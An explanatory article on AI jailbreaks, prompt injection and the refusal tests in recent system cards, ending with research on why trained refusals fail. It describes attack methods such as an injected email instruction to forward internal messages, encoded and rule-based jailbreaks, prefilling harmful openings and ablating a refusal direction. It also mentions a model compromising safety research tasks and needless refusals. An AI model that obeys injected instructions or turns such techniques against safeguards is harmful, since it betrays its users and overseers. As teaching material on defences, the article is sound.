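# Jailbreak defences and the safety evaluations published with new AI models

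## What jailbreaks, refusals and system cards are

A jailbreak is a prompt, script or program a user builds to get an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The term comes from removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. A safeguard is anything that stops or limits misuse of a model, including its trained refusals, separate programs that block requests, account checks, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their safeguards before a launch and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card.

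### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a network trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. At that stage it will continue almost any text, including harmful instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant in a second stage, called post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that this stage aims to make the model behave in line with a written constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If answers that decline to write malware score higher than answers that provide it, the model learns to decline. A refusal is this trained behaviour of declining a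 harmful request, as opposed to a block that a separate system imposes.

Training only makes a refusal a more likely continuation after certain kinds of request, and how much more likely depends on the wording, the language and the conversation so far. It doesn't add a rule to the software that checks for malware and stops. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, with no extra safeguards, and the model refused in 90.3% of the runs. The average doesn't show whether it was inconsistent on many prompts or consistently failed on a few. Anthropic's reviewers also found that in long conversations the model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. It was slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona once the user had presented the request as an academic or historical exercise, whereas a hard-coded ban on the topic would have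 blocked that version of the request too.

Developers can also leave out most of this training to produce a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals for testing inside a laboratory. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to measure how well the model could run a deceptive social media campaign in a simulated environment. That version scored close to the maximum, while the fully trained model refused the same tasks. Refusal training therefore leaves the ability in place but makes the model unlikely to use it on request, and a jailbreak is an attempt to undo that effect.

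### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers define jailbreaks differently. In the Astra card, OpenAI defines them as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training", which limits the term to attacks on the model itself. Anthropic uses the term for any deliberate way around a system's safeguards, including custom programs and chains of several models as well as prompts. The wider definition is more useful because an attacker who gets past the model's refusals may still have to get past the other safeguards around it.

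Jailbreaks vary in breadth, which is one of the four axes on which Anthropic grades their severity. A universal jailbreak unblocks most or all harmful tasks in a domain, such as cyberattacks, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each task. A narrow jailbreak works only for a particular task or a small group of tasks.

Prompt injection is a different attack from a jailbreak, although the two often appear in the same chapter. The hostile text is in material that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. In Anthropic's example, an email contains a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to some address. The user asks an AI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) to summarise the inbox, and if the attack succeeds, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had asked. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection,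 whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Refusal training helps less against prompt injection because forwarding email is an ordinary request, and the model has to identify who gave the instruction.

Companies also use the term "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI calls it "direct" when a user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions, and calls the email type "indirect". Anthropic uses "prompt injection" on its own to mean the indirect type, which keeps the term distinct from jailbreaks.

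### The layers one request passes through

Suppose a user wants a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Restricted access determines which model the user can reach before they type anything. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone but limits Mythos 5.1, the same network with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, to people and organisations it has vetted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a similar arrangement, which at first limits advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

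OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk, so its models may answer a request from one person and refuse the same request from another.

The product then places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message. These instructions work only through the model reading them, but their effect can be large. On Anthropic's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.5% of harmful test requests, compared with 94.7% without a system prompt. Businesses that use the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, have to supply such instructions themselves.

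Automated filters look for signs of misuse as the model processes text. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. A probe is a small classifier that uses little compute and reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, instead of the text. For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic and pass anything that looks cyber-related to a larger classifier, so only a fraction of conversations needs the more compute-intensive check. The results from both together determine whether to block.

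If the filters let the request through, the model's refusal training is the remaining defence against giving the user the exploit. If they flag it, Fable 5.1 on most interfaces hands the request to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answers some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused, so Fable 5.1 measured slightly less aligned in Anthropic's tests with its fallbacks than without them.

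Some monitoring takes place after the model has answered. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as the last part of its approach, after refusals and classifiers. It cannot withdraw an answer already given, but it can find abuse that isn't visible in any single message and stop the next request.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes measures that come before all of these. They involve filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or training a model to unlearn it, so that the model lacks the knowledge. Only these measures and refusal training remain part of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. When people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't check accounts, require a classifier or monitor use, and users can try to train the refusals away.

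A test result therefore means little without knowing which layers were switched on. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra card on the model without its production safeguards, and notes that they cover only one layer. A poor score in such a test exaggerates the danger from the finished product. Testing only the finished product, however, can hide weaknesses in the model itself. SecureBio, an outside tester of biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that versions with full production safeguards refused every request in a benchmark on evading screening, while an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

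### What a system card covers

The longest cards run to more than 200 pages. The usual parts, with the kind of test that Anthropic ran for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are these:

| Part | What the tests look at |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages; conversations in which a simulated user steers towards harm |
| Harmless requests | Sensitive but legitimate prompts in the same areas, to catch needless refusals |
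| Child safety and mental health | Requests and conversations about abuse, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders |
| Bias | Even-handedness on political subjects; a standard set of questions on social bias |
| Misuse of agents | Requests for malware, surveillance or influence campaigns, put to a model that can act |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions in the material an agent reads while coding, browsing or using a computer |
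| Dangerous capabilities | Possible help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| Alignment | Lying, cheating on tasks and evading oversight, including at the model's own initiative |
| Robustness of safeguards | Attempts by staff, contractors and automated attackers to get past the defences |

Smaller releases get shorter system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has chapters on disallowed content, robustness, health, factual errors, bias and dangerous capabilities, but none on alignment.

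The last row of the table is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose, by hand or by machine, to find its weaknesses before others do. A static test instead runs a fixed set of prompts, often with known jailbreaks, once against each model. It takes little effort to run and makes models easy to compare, but a developer can train a model against the known attacks and leave it vulnerable to new ones. Red-teamers try to provide an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes its approach in response to what the defence blocks.

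Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card in-house, so a system card is largely a company's account of its own product. Outside testers provide some independent checks, including two government bodies that recur in the cards. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models and their safeguards, often before release. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does similar work. Both helped the security company Gray Swan build the prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic used. Cards also contain mistakes, and their publishers later correct some of them. OpenAI revised the health scores in the Astra card nineteen days after publishing it because a test had been misconfigured.

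### Why developers publish them

The practice rests partly on companies' own promises. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the next threshold, "Critical", the requirement also covers development. Anthropic commits in its Responsible Scaling Policy to test regularly for catastrophic risks and to publish the findings. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine of them, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under such a policy, a company's case for releasing a dangerous model depends on its safeguard tests.

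California law has since given developers a second reason to publish. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* that the governor had signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and according to the National Law Review its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. Every covered developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The required contents include the release date, the forms of output, the intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The summary does not list a refusal score, and a typical system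 card contains much more than the items it does list.

The European counterpart to the Californian law is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has one compliance framework for both. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers legal duties. It exists alongside the company's older voluntary framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on computing thresholds set in law.

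### How to read the scores

Two rates recur throughout the cards. In their simplest form they are:

attack success rate = attempts that produce harmful help ÷ all attempts

over-refusal rate = harmless requests declined or blocked ÷ all harmless requests

For a classifier, an over-refusal is a false positive. The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate should be read together, because a model that declines every request lets no attacks succeed but has the worst possible over-refusal rate. Tests also use different denominators for the attack success rate. Some count attempts, while others count attacked tasks and treat an attack as successful if any attempt on the task succeeds.

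That choice can change the picture completely. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. That chance reaches 50% after 69 tries and 95% after 299. A developer could truthfully report that this model resists 99% of attacks even though a patient attacker can expect to get through. Cutting the success rate per try to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 tries to about 10%.

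OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test allows n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. With 100 attempts, the model in the example would pass 37% of the time. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI warns that results get noisier as n grows, because the automated grader must also be right every time. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand would fail a model that never gave unsafe help in about a tenth of 100-attempt runs.

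Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of at least one success. In one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning mode on, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about 18 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only seven because its successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios. The formula can also give too low an estimate when an attacker is adaptive, because the attacker can learn from each blocked attempt and improve the odds of the next.

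Refusal training and classifiers lower p. Account checks and monitoring mostly lower n, since a long run of failed attempts is suspicious, and Anthropic notes that repeated tries increase the chance of detection. Nothing limits n for someone running an open-weight model at home. The formula gives only the odds of a first success. The value of that success depends on the jailbreak's breadth, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it for other tasks until the developer notices and fixes it.

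## The routine tests of refusal in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic give each new model much the same refusal tests as the last one, so that its scores can be compared with those of the model it replaces. Most are static tests scored by an automated grader. They cover common harmful requests, such as those about drugs, hate speech and self-harm, whereas developers bring in red teams to attack the safeguards against serious hacking.

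### StrongREJECT and OpenAI's version of it

In 2025 OpenAI's standard jailbreak test was an adaptation of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers at the time were announcing jailbreaks with very high success rates, and many of the answers behind those rates were useless. The common way of grading was to count an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. A model that agreed to help and then gave vague or false instructions therefore counted as broken. Souly and colleagues found that many published jailbreaks worked only in this sense, and that some of them made the model less capable in general. Their grader scores usefulness as well as compliance:

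score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies but says nothing useful scores close to 0.

OpenAI continued to test with known jailbreaks but changed the grading. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the company inserts a known jailbreak into a request from its disallowed-content tests, then grades the answer with the same policy graders it uses for those tests. The metric, not_unsafe, is the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. It doesn't measure usefulness separately, so an answer that complies but teaches the attacker nothing could pass or fail, depending on how the grader applies the policy.

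OpenAI also removed every item on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Without that step the test was "highly saturated", meaning that the models scored too close to the maximum to tell apart. Filtering makes differences easier to see, but it lowers every score. If the full set had 1,000 items and OpenAI removed 600 that every model passed, a model that failed 49 of the remaining 400 would score 0.878 on the filtered set and 0.951 on the full one. A filtered score therefore exaggerates how often the known jailbreaks work. It also depends on which models OpenAI used to choose the items, so it can't be compared with another company's StrongREJECT result.

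### The fall from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.2 Instant

GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.975 on the filtered set, up from 0.959 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, scored 0.878, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. Instant's share of unsafe answers therefore rose fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%. One release earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did better than its predecessor, which scored 0.850, and GPT-5.2 Instant lost more than three quarters of that gain.

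OpenAI examined the failures and attributed some to grader error. It wrote that the rest appeared to be a regression "in some cases under the illicit category", which it would investigate for future updates. It didn't say how many failures had each cause. At least part of the fall was probably real, because grader error would have to account for about 80% of GPT-5.2 Instant's failures to bring it level with GPT-5.1 Instant, and for more if the grader had also wrongly failed some of the older model's answers. GPT-5.2 Instant also scored lower on illicit requests without a jailbreak (0.827, against 0.853 for GPT-5.1 Instant), which is weak evidence of a real fall.

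The grader made mistakes in the image tests too. OpenAI examined the self-harm failures by hand and found harmless answers that the grader had marked as unsafe. Checking failures can't reveal unsafe answers that the grader marked as safe, so corrections of this kind can only raise a score.

OpenAI used the same adaptation of StrongREJECT for GPT-5.2-Codex, its coding model, but had moved to a different jailbreak test by the release of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. OpenAI says the attacker in the new test holds a conversation, using strategies from the company's own red-teaming, and can probe, adapt and escalate. The grader judges whether an answer would meaningfully help someone do harm, which is closer to what Souly and colleagues intended. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its direct predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI published the results as a graph and called them "directional rather than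 definitive", since it was still changing the test and expected the comparison between models to shift. The graph suggests that the newer model may be easier to jailbreak, but it is weak evidence of how much easier.

### Comparable scores and small declines

The GPT-5.5 Instant card also has a test of disallowed requests with no jailbreak added. OpenAI's older standard tests had become saturated, so it built this one from conversations that resemble difficult real ones, choosing cases its existing models handled badly. The error rates therefore don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI ran the test on the model alone, without the further safeguard against graphic sexual content that it adds in production.

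OpenAI called the new model comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in every category except gore, where the score fell from 0.867 to 0.703, and sexual content, where it fell from 0.857 to 0.806. "Comparable" here means that an exact McNemar test found no statistically significant difference. The test uses only the prompts on which one model passed and the other failed, and calculates how likely such a lopsided split would be if the two models were equally good. With few prompts, it can easily miss a real decline. Six of the eight scores fell. The score for hate fell by 7.7 points, more than the score for sexual content, but the drop wasn't significant, perhaps because the hate set is smaller. OpenAI doesn't give the sizes of the test sets.

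Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a slow decline. For sexual content involving minors, the Instant versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810. In this card, OpenAI tested only the drop from 5.3 to 5.5 and found that it wasn't statistically significant. It doesn't comment on the total drop of 0.114.

### Anthropic's tests of requests and conversations

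Anthropic's basic refusal test uses plain harmful requests rather than a list of jailbreaks. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the June 2026 predecessors of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with single prompts from 16 policy areas in English and six other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the answer didn't facilitate the harm. Anthropic measures the over-refusal rate with a matching set of sensitive but legitimate prompts.

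In the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aim and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own marking scheme, so comparing a model's scores for child safety and elections doesn't show which it handles better.

Anthropic runs these tests both through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai, its consumer site, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. In September Anthropic published results for Fable 5.1 alongside new figures for Fable 5:

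| Test | Fable 5, June card | Fable 5, September card | Fable 5.1, September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, API | 96.94% | 96.94% | 94.67% |
| Harmless responses, claude.ai | 98.51% | 99.54% | 99.53% |
| Over-refusal, API | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Over-refusal, claude.ai | 0.49% | 0.59% | 0.34% |
| Child safety conversations, API | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| Child safety conversations, claude.ai | 96% | 98% | 100% |
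| Self-harm conversations, API | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Self-harm conversations, claude.ai | 96% | 100% | 94% |

These are no longer the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on 9 November.

### Why Fable 5.1 scored lower on the API

On the API, Fable 5 gave harmful answers to about 3.1% of harmful prompts, and Fable 5.1 to 5.3%. The margins of error, 0.21 and 0.73 points, are too small to explain the difference. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers on and Fable 5.1 without the extra production safeguards, but that can't explain much of the difference either. Mythos 5, which is the same network as Fable 5, was tested without such safeguards and gave harmful answers to only about 2.9% of the prompts (a score of 97.09%).

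Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with its previous release, Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%, and traced most of the gap between their scores to requests about illegal drugs. Requests about disordered eating and targeted violence contributed less. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical detail. In one test it declined to name a dose for injection, then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately marks such answers strictly to catch a wider range of possible failures, and the grader flagged many that actively discouraged drug use. Some answers graded as harmful may therefore be advice that a drug charity would give.

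A similar leak occurred in an election test. A user asked repeatedly, in different words, for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining but described how to make one. A grader that checked only for a refusal would have passed that answer.

Anthropic had already reported this weakness on drugs in June, when Mythos 5 leaned towards helping if the user seemed set to go ahead regardless. It rewrote the claude.ai system prompt so that the model would withhold specific usage guidance, such as doses and drug combinations, but still give information that could immediately save a life. It also said that training the model to make this distinction was "a priority for future releases". Fable 5.1 then did worse in the same area on the API but almost perfectly overall on claude.ai, which suggests that the fix still depended on the system prompt.

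The system prompt that made Fable 5.1's answers safer on claude.ai also raised over-refusal from zero to 0.34%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. If 10 in every 1,000 sensitive requests were harmful, the prompt would prevent about half a harmful answer on average and cause three or four needless refusals. The trade-off could still be worthwhile, since a refused user can often rephrase the question.

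Anthropic's tests of coding agents show the same trade-off. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious coding requests, down from 95.41% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, while the success rate on permitted security work rose from 91.12% to 99.64%. Mythos 5 would look less safe to anyone who considered only refusals, but a security engineer would find that it obstructed their work less.

### What conversations reveal that single prompts miss

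Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to single prompts about suicide and self-harm 99.3% of the time without a system prompt. In conversations on the subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases. A conversation gives the model more chances to go wrong, and the marking scheme also covers subtler faults than giving dangerous information. For example, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a way to regulate emotions or get relief, even while discouraging it and directing the user towards human support.

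The system prompt raised the score from 60% to 94% but didn't fix every problem. In June, Anthropic had found that the system prompt did less to reduce validation of self-harm as a coping method than to reduce other problems. Anthropic added more instructions about it for Fable 5.1, which helped only partly. In the election conversations, Fable 5.1 scored 90% on the API and 88% on claude.ai, so the prompt made no measurable difference there.

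These conversation scores are much less precise than those for single prompts. The 60% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way. If that is a conventional 95% interval, it corresponds to about 50 independent conversations, which is enough to detect only a large change between releases.

OpenAI's closest equivalent also uses a simulated user, but it scores each message instead of each conversation. On self-harm, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913, meaning 91.3% of its messages complied with policy. If each message had that chance independently, only about 40% of ten-message conversations would be free of violations. The 91% therefore can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's 60%, and GPT-5.5 Instant isn't necessarily the worse model, because the scenarios and marking also differ.

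### Known attacks and new ones

Prompt injection scores depend heavily on whether the attacks are new. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with hostile instructions in simulated email connectors, and the Instant model scored 0.997, up from 0.575 for GPT-5.1 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant later scored 0.992 on attacks in connectors. But OpenAI had drawn the GPT-5.2 test items from the same data it used for training, and warned that the scores don't represent the model's ability to handle new attacks. Anthropic reports results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. In a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from public competitions, an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% against Fable 5. Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade, its automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios it then attacked. Against Fable 5.1, this version succeeded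 in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Probes for injected instructions cut the rate to 12.80%. All the successes came from answers by Opus 4.8, the fallback model, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic considers the setup far easier for the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker couldn't practise on the target.

Like the first of these prompt injection tests, the adapted StrongREJECT test contains only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that a model resists users who copy jailbreaks from the internet. Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security" and cites research in which adaptive attackers got past published defences.

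### Scores that change between cards

Saturated tests have to change to remain useful, but each change makes it harder to follow a model line over time. For example, Fable 5's harmless response rate on the claude.ai test was 98.51% in the June card and 99.54% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates" and doesn't say what changed in this case. Someone who compared Fable 5.1's 99.53% with the June figure would conclude that harmful answers had fallen by about two thirds, although the two models' scores in the September card are nearly identical.

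OpenAI's figures vary more. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.946 in a category called violence. By May 2026, OpenAI had renamed the category "gore", which it said did not change the underlying test, and the same model scored 0.766. The model's scores in the illicit category rose, from 0.827 in December to 0.959 for violent requests and 0.947 for nonviolent ones when OpenAI later reported them separately. No weighted average of those two scores could equal 0.827, so the prompts, the grader or the model must have changed. OpenAI notes that it uses the latest versions of older models and that scores vary between runs, which leaves all three possible.

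Replacing a test can also change what counts as a failure. For Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote its violence prompts to focus less on rhetoric and more on practical planning. For Fable 5.1, it replaced its tests of online influence campaigns with 16 new scenarios, each producing ten conversations, and began to count partial help as harmful. These are sensible improvements, but a lower score on a revised test wouldn't show that the model had become more willing to help with harmful requests.

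The most reliable comparison is therefore between models in the same card, tested under the same settings. Comparing scores between the two companies is much less informative. OpenAI chose prompts that its own models had struggled with, so its score of 0.81 in one category and Anthropic's 99% overall don't show that Claude is safer than GPT.

### The complaint about reassuring summaries

Developers also choose which results to put in their summaries. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, criticised Anthropic's choices in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Simula objected that Anthropic had reported regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and named three: Mythos 5 was more likely to compromise safety research tasks in a UK AISI test, less effective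 at blocking prompt injection, and worse at handling self-harm risks. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regarded the problem as common to the industry.

The complaint is weak on self-harm, because Anthropic disclosed a possible decline there. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card first describes the models as similar to earlier ones, but two sentences later it mentions "some regressions" in discussions of suicide and self-harm. The chapter gives the figures as 54% for Mythos 5 and 70% for Mythos Preview on the API. With margins of error of 14 and 13 points, chance alone could produce that gap. Anthropic's reviewers still described the new model as slightly weaker, partly because it more often suggested clinically contested substitutes for self-harm.

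Simula has a better case on prompt injection. The executive summary describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, citing the coding and computer-use tests, where Mythos 5 scored between the other two. It leaves out the browser test, in which attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 2.0% against Mythos Preview and 0.5% against Opus 4.8, with the safeguards Anthropic had deployed at the time. That result appears only in the chapter, which also reports that Anthropic responded with new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test and that it planned to deploy.

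In its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI wrote that both new versions were generally on par with or better than their predecessors on disallowed content. In the card's table, GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on hate (0.802, down from 0.897) and harassment (0.770, down from 0.836). The text doesn't mention either drop, but it does discuss the drop on StrongREJECT directly under the scores.

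In all these cases the developers published the figures that made the criticism possible. Simula also credits Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data. Its other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest capability results in Anthropic's card, because they depend on internal testing frameworks or on settings that the public API doesn't offer. The refusal scores are similarly hard to reproduce, because Anthropic's own staff and models write the conversations and do the marking.

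## Experiments on why trained refusals fail under adversarial prompts

System cards report how often a model's refusals fail but seldom explain why. Researchers have looked for the causes since 2023, first by attacking commercial models through their ordinary interfaces and later by examining the activations of open-weight models. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from models far smaller than those OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

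### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why trained refusals fail and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models. One is "competing objectives". Chat models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker might add harmless-looking rules about wording that exclude the usual phrases of a refusal. The model has been trained to follow such rules, and once it has begun a cooperative answer, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation.

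GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of 32 harmful prompts from the companies' own red-teaming when asked directly, and to eight when the prompt included rules of this kind. When the researchers reversed the rules, it gave none. The reversed prompt was about as long and as odd as the original, so the content of the rules must have made the difference.

The other cause is "mismatched generalisation", which means that a model learns to understand far more kinds of text in pretraining than its safety training covers. Wei and colleagues encoded the harmful requests in a standard format that looks like gibberish to a person. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't decode the requests.

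The best combinations of techniques worked on 94% of the prompts against GPT-4 and 84% against Claude v1.3. For every prompt, at least one of the 28 attacks worked. Claude v1.3 refused all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but other types of attack still worked on it. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so these rates would be lower under the stricter grading that Souly and colleagues later introduced.

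Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. The conflict between objectives comes from how developers train models, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. Both models they tested are now obsolete, but newer evidence still fits both causes. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, an academic pretext, which appeals to a model's helpfulness, still made Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly more permissive. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model blocks individually can succeed when combined, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

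The explanation is incomplete. Companies don't publish their safety training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as poorly understood.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

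A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. For a request x and a harmful answer made up of tokens h₁, h₂ and so on,

P(harmful answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make harmful answers rare by lowering only the chance that the model starts one. If the chance of a harmful opening falls from 50% to 0.1% while the chance of continuing it stays at 90%, harmful answers fall from 45% to 0.09%. But an attacker who can supply the opening will still get a harmful answer 90% of the time.

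Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training worked largely by changing the first few words of a model's answers. They tested two families of small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama model opened 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases. Its base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started the base model's answers with a stock apology and refusal, with no other change, that rate fell to 2.1%.

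They also ran the experiment in reverse. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and given 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. To see where training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each position:

D = Σ P(w) log [P(w) ÷ Q(w)]

Here P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities that the trained and base models assign to each possible next token w. A divergence of zero means the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

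Ordinary training data helps explain the pattern. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the grader has almost no harmful continuations to penalise. Shallow training also explains why repeated sampling can work as a jailbreak, since the attacker needs only one answer that doesn't open with a refusal.

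Later work suggests that a model can recognise that its answer is harmful and still continue it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the model's internal signal of harm became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer. The signal appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and was much weaker in the tokens of the answer itself. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers disabled neurons that were critical for reasoning. The model reasoned much worse but refused about as well as before, which suggests that its refusals had depended on simpler patterns.

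### The refusal direction

The activations at one point in a network form a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average positions for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in this space. When they removed the activations' component along that direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

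Removing the direction raised the attack success rate on a standard benchmark from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, the rate rose from zero to only 22.6% with the default system prompt, but reached 79.9% without it. So the system prompt could still produce many refusals after the direction was gone. The models' general abilities hardly changed. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 79.9% on a broad knowledge test before the removal and 79.8% after.

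This intervention requires access to the model's parameters, but prompts can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues tested a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a string of characters that a program had optimised to defeat refusals. Appending the string to harmful requests suppressed the refusal direction almost to its level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The parts of the network that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. That analysis covered one small model and one string, but *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reported broader tests, in which every attack weakened a shared refusal feature in most cases.

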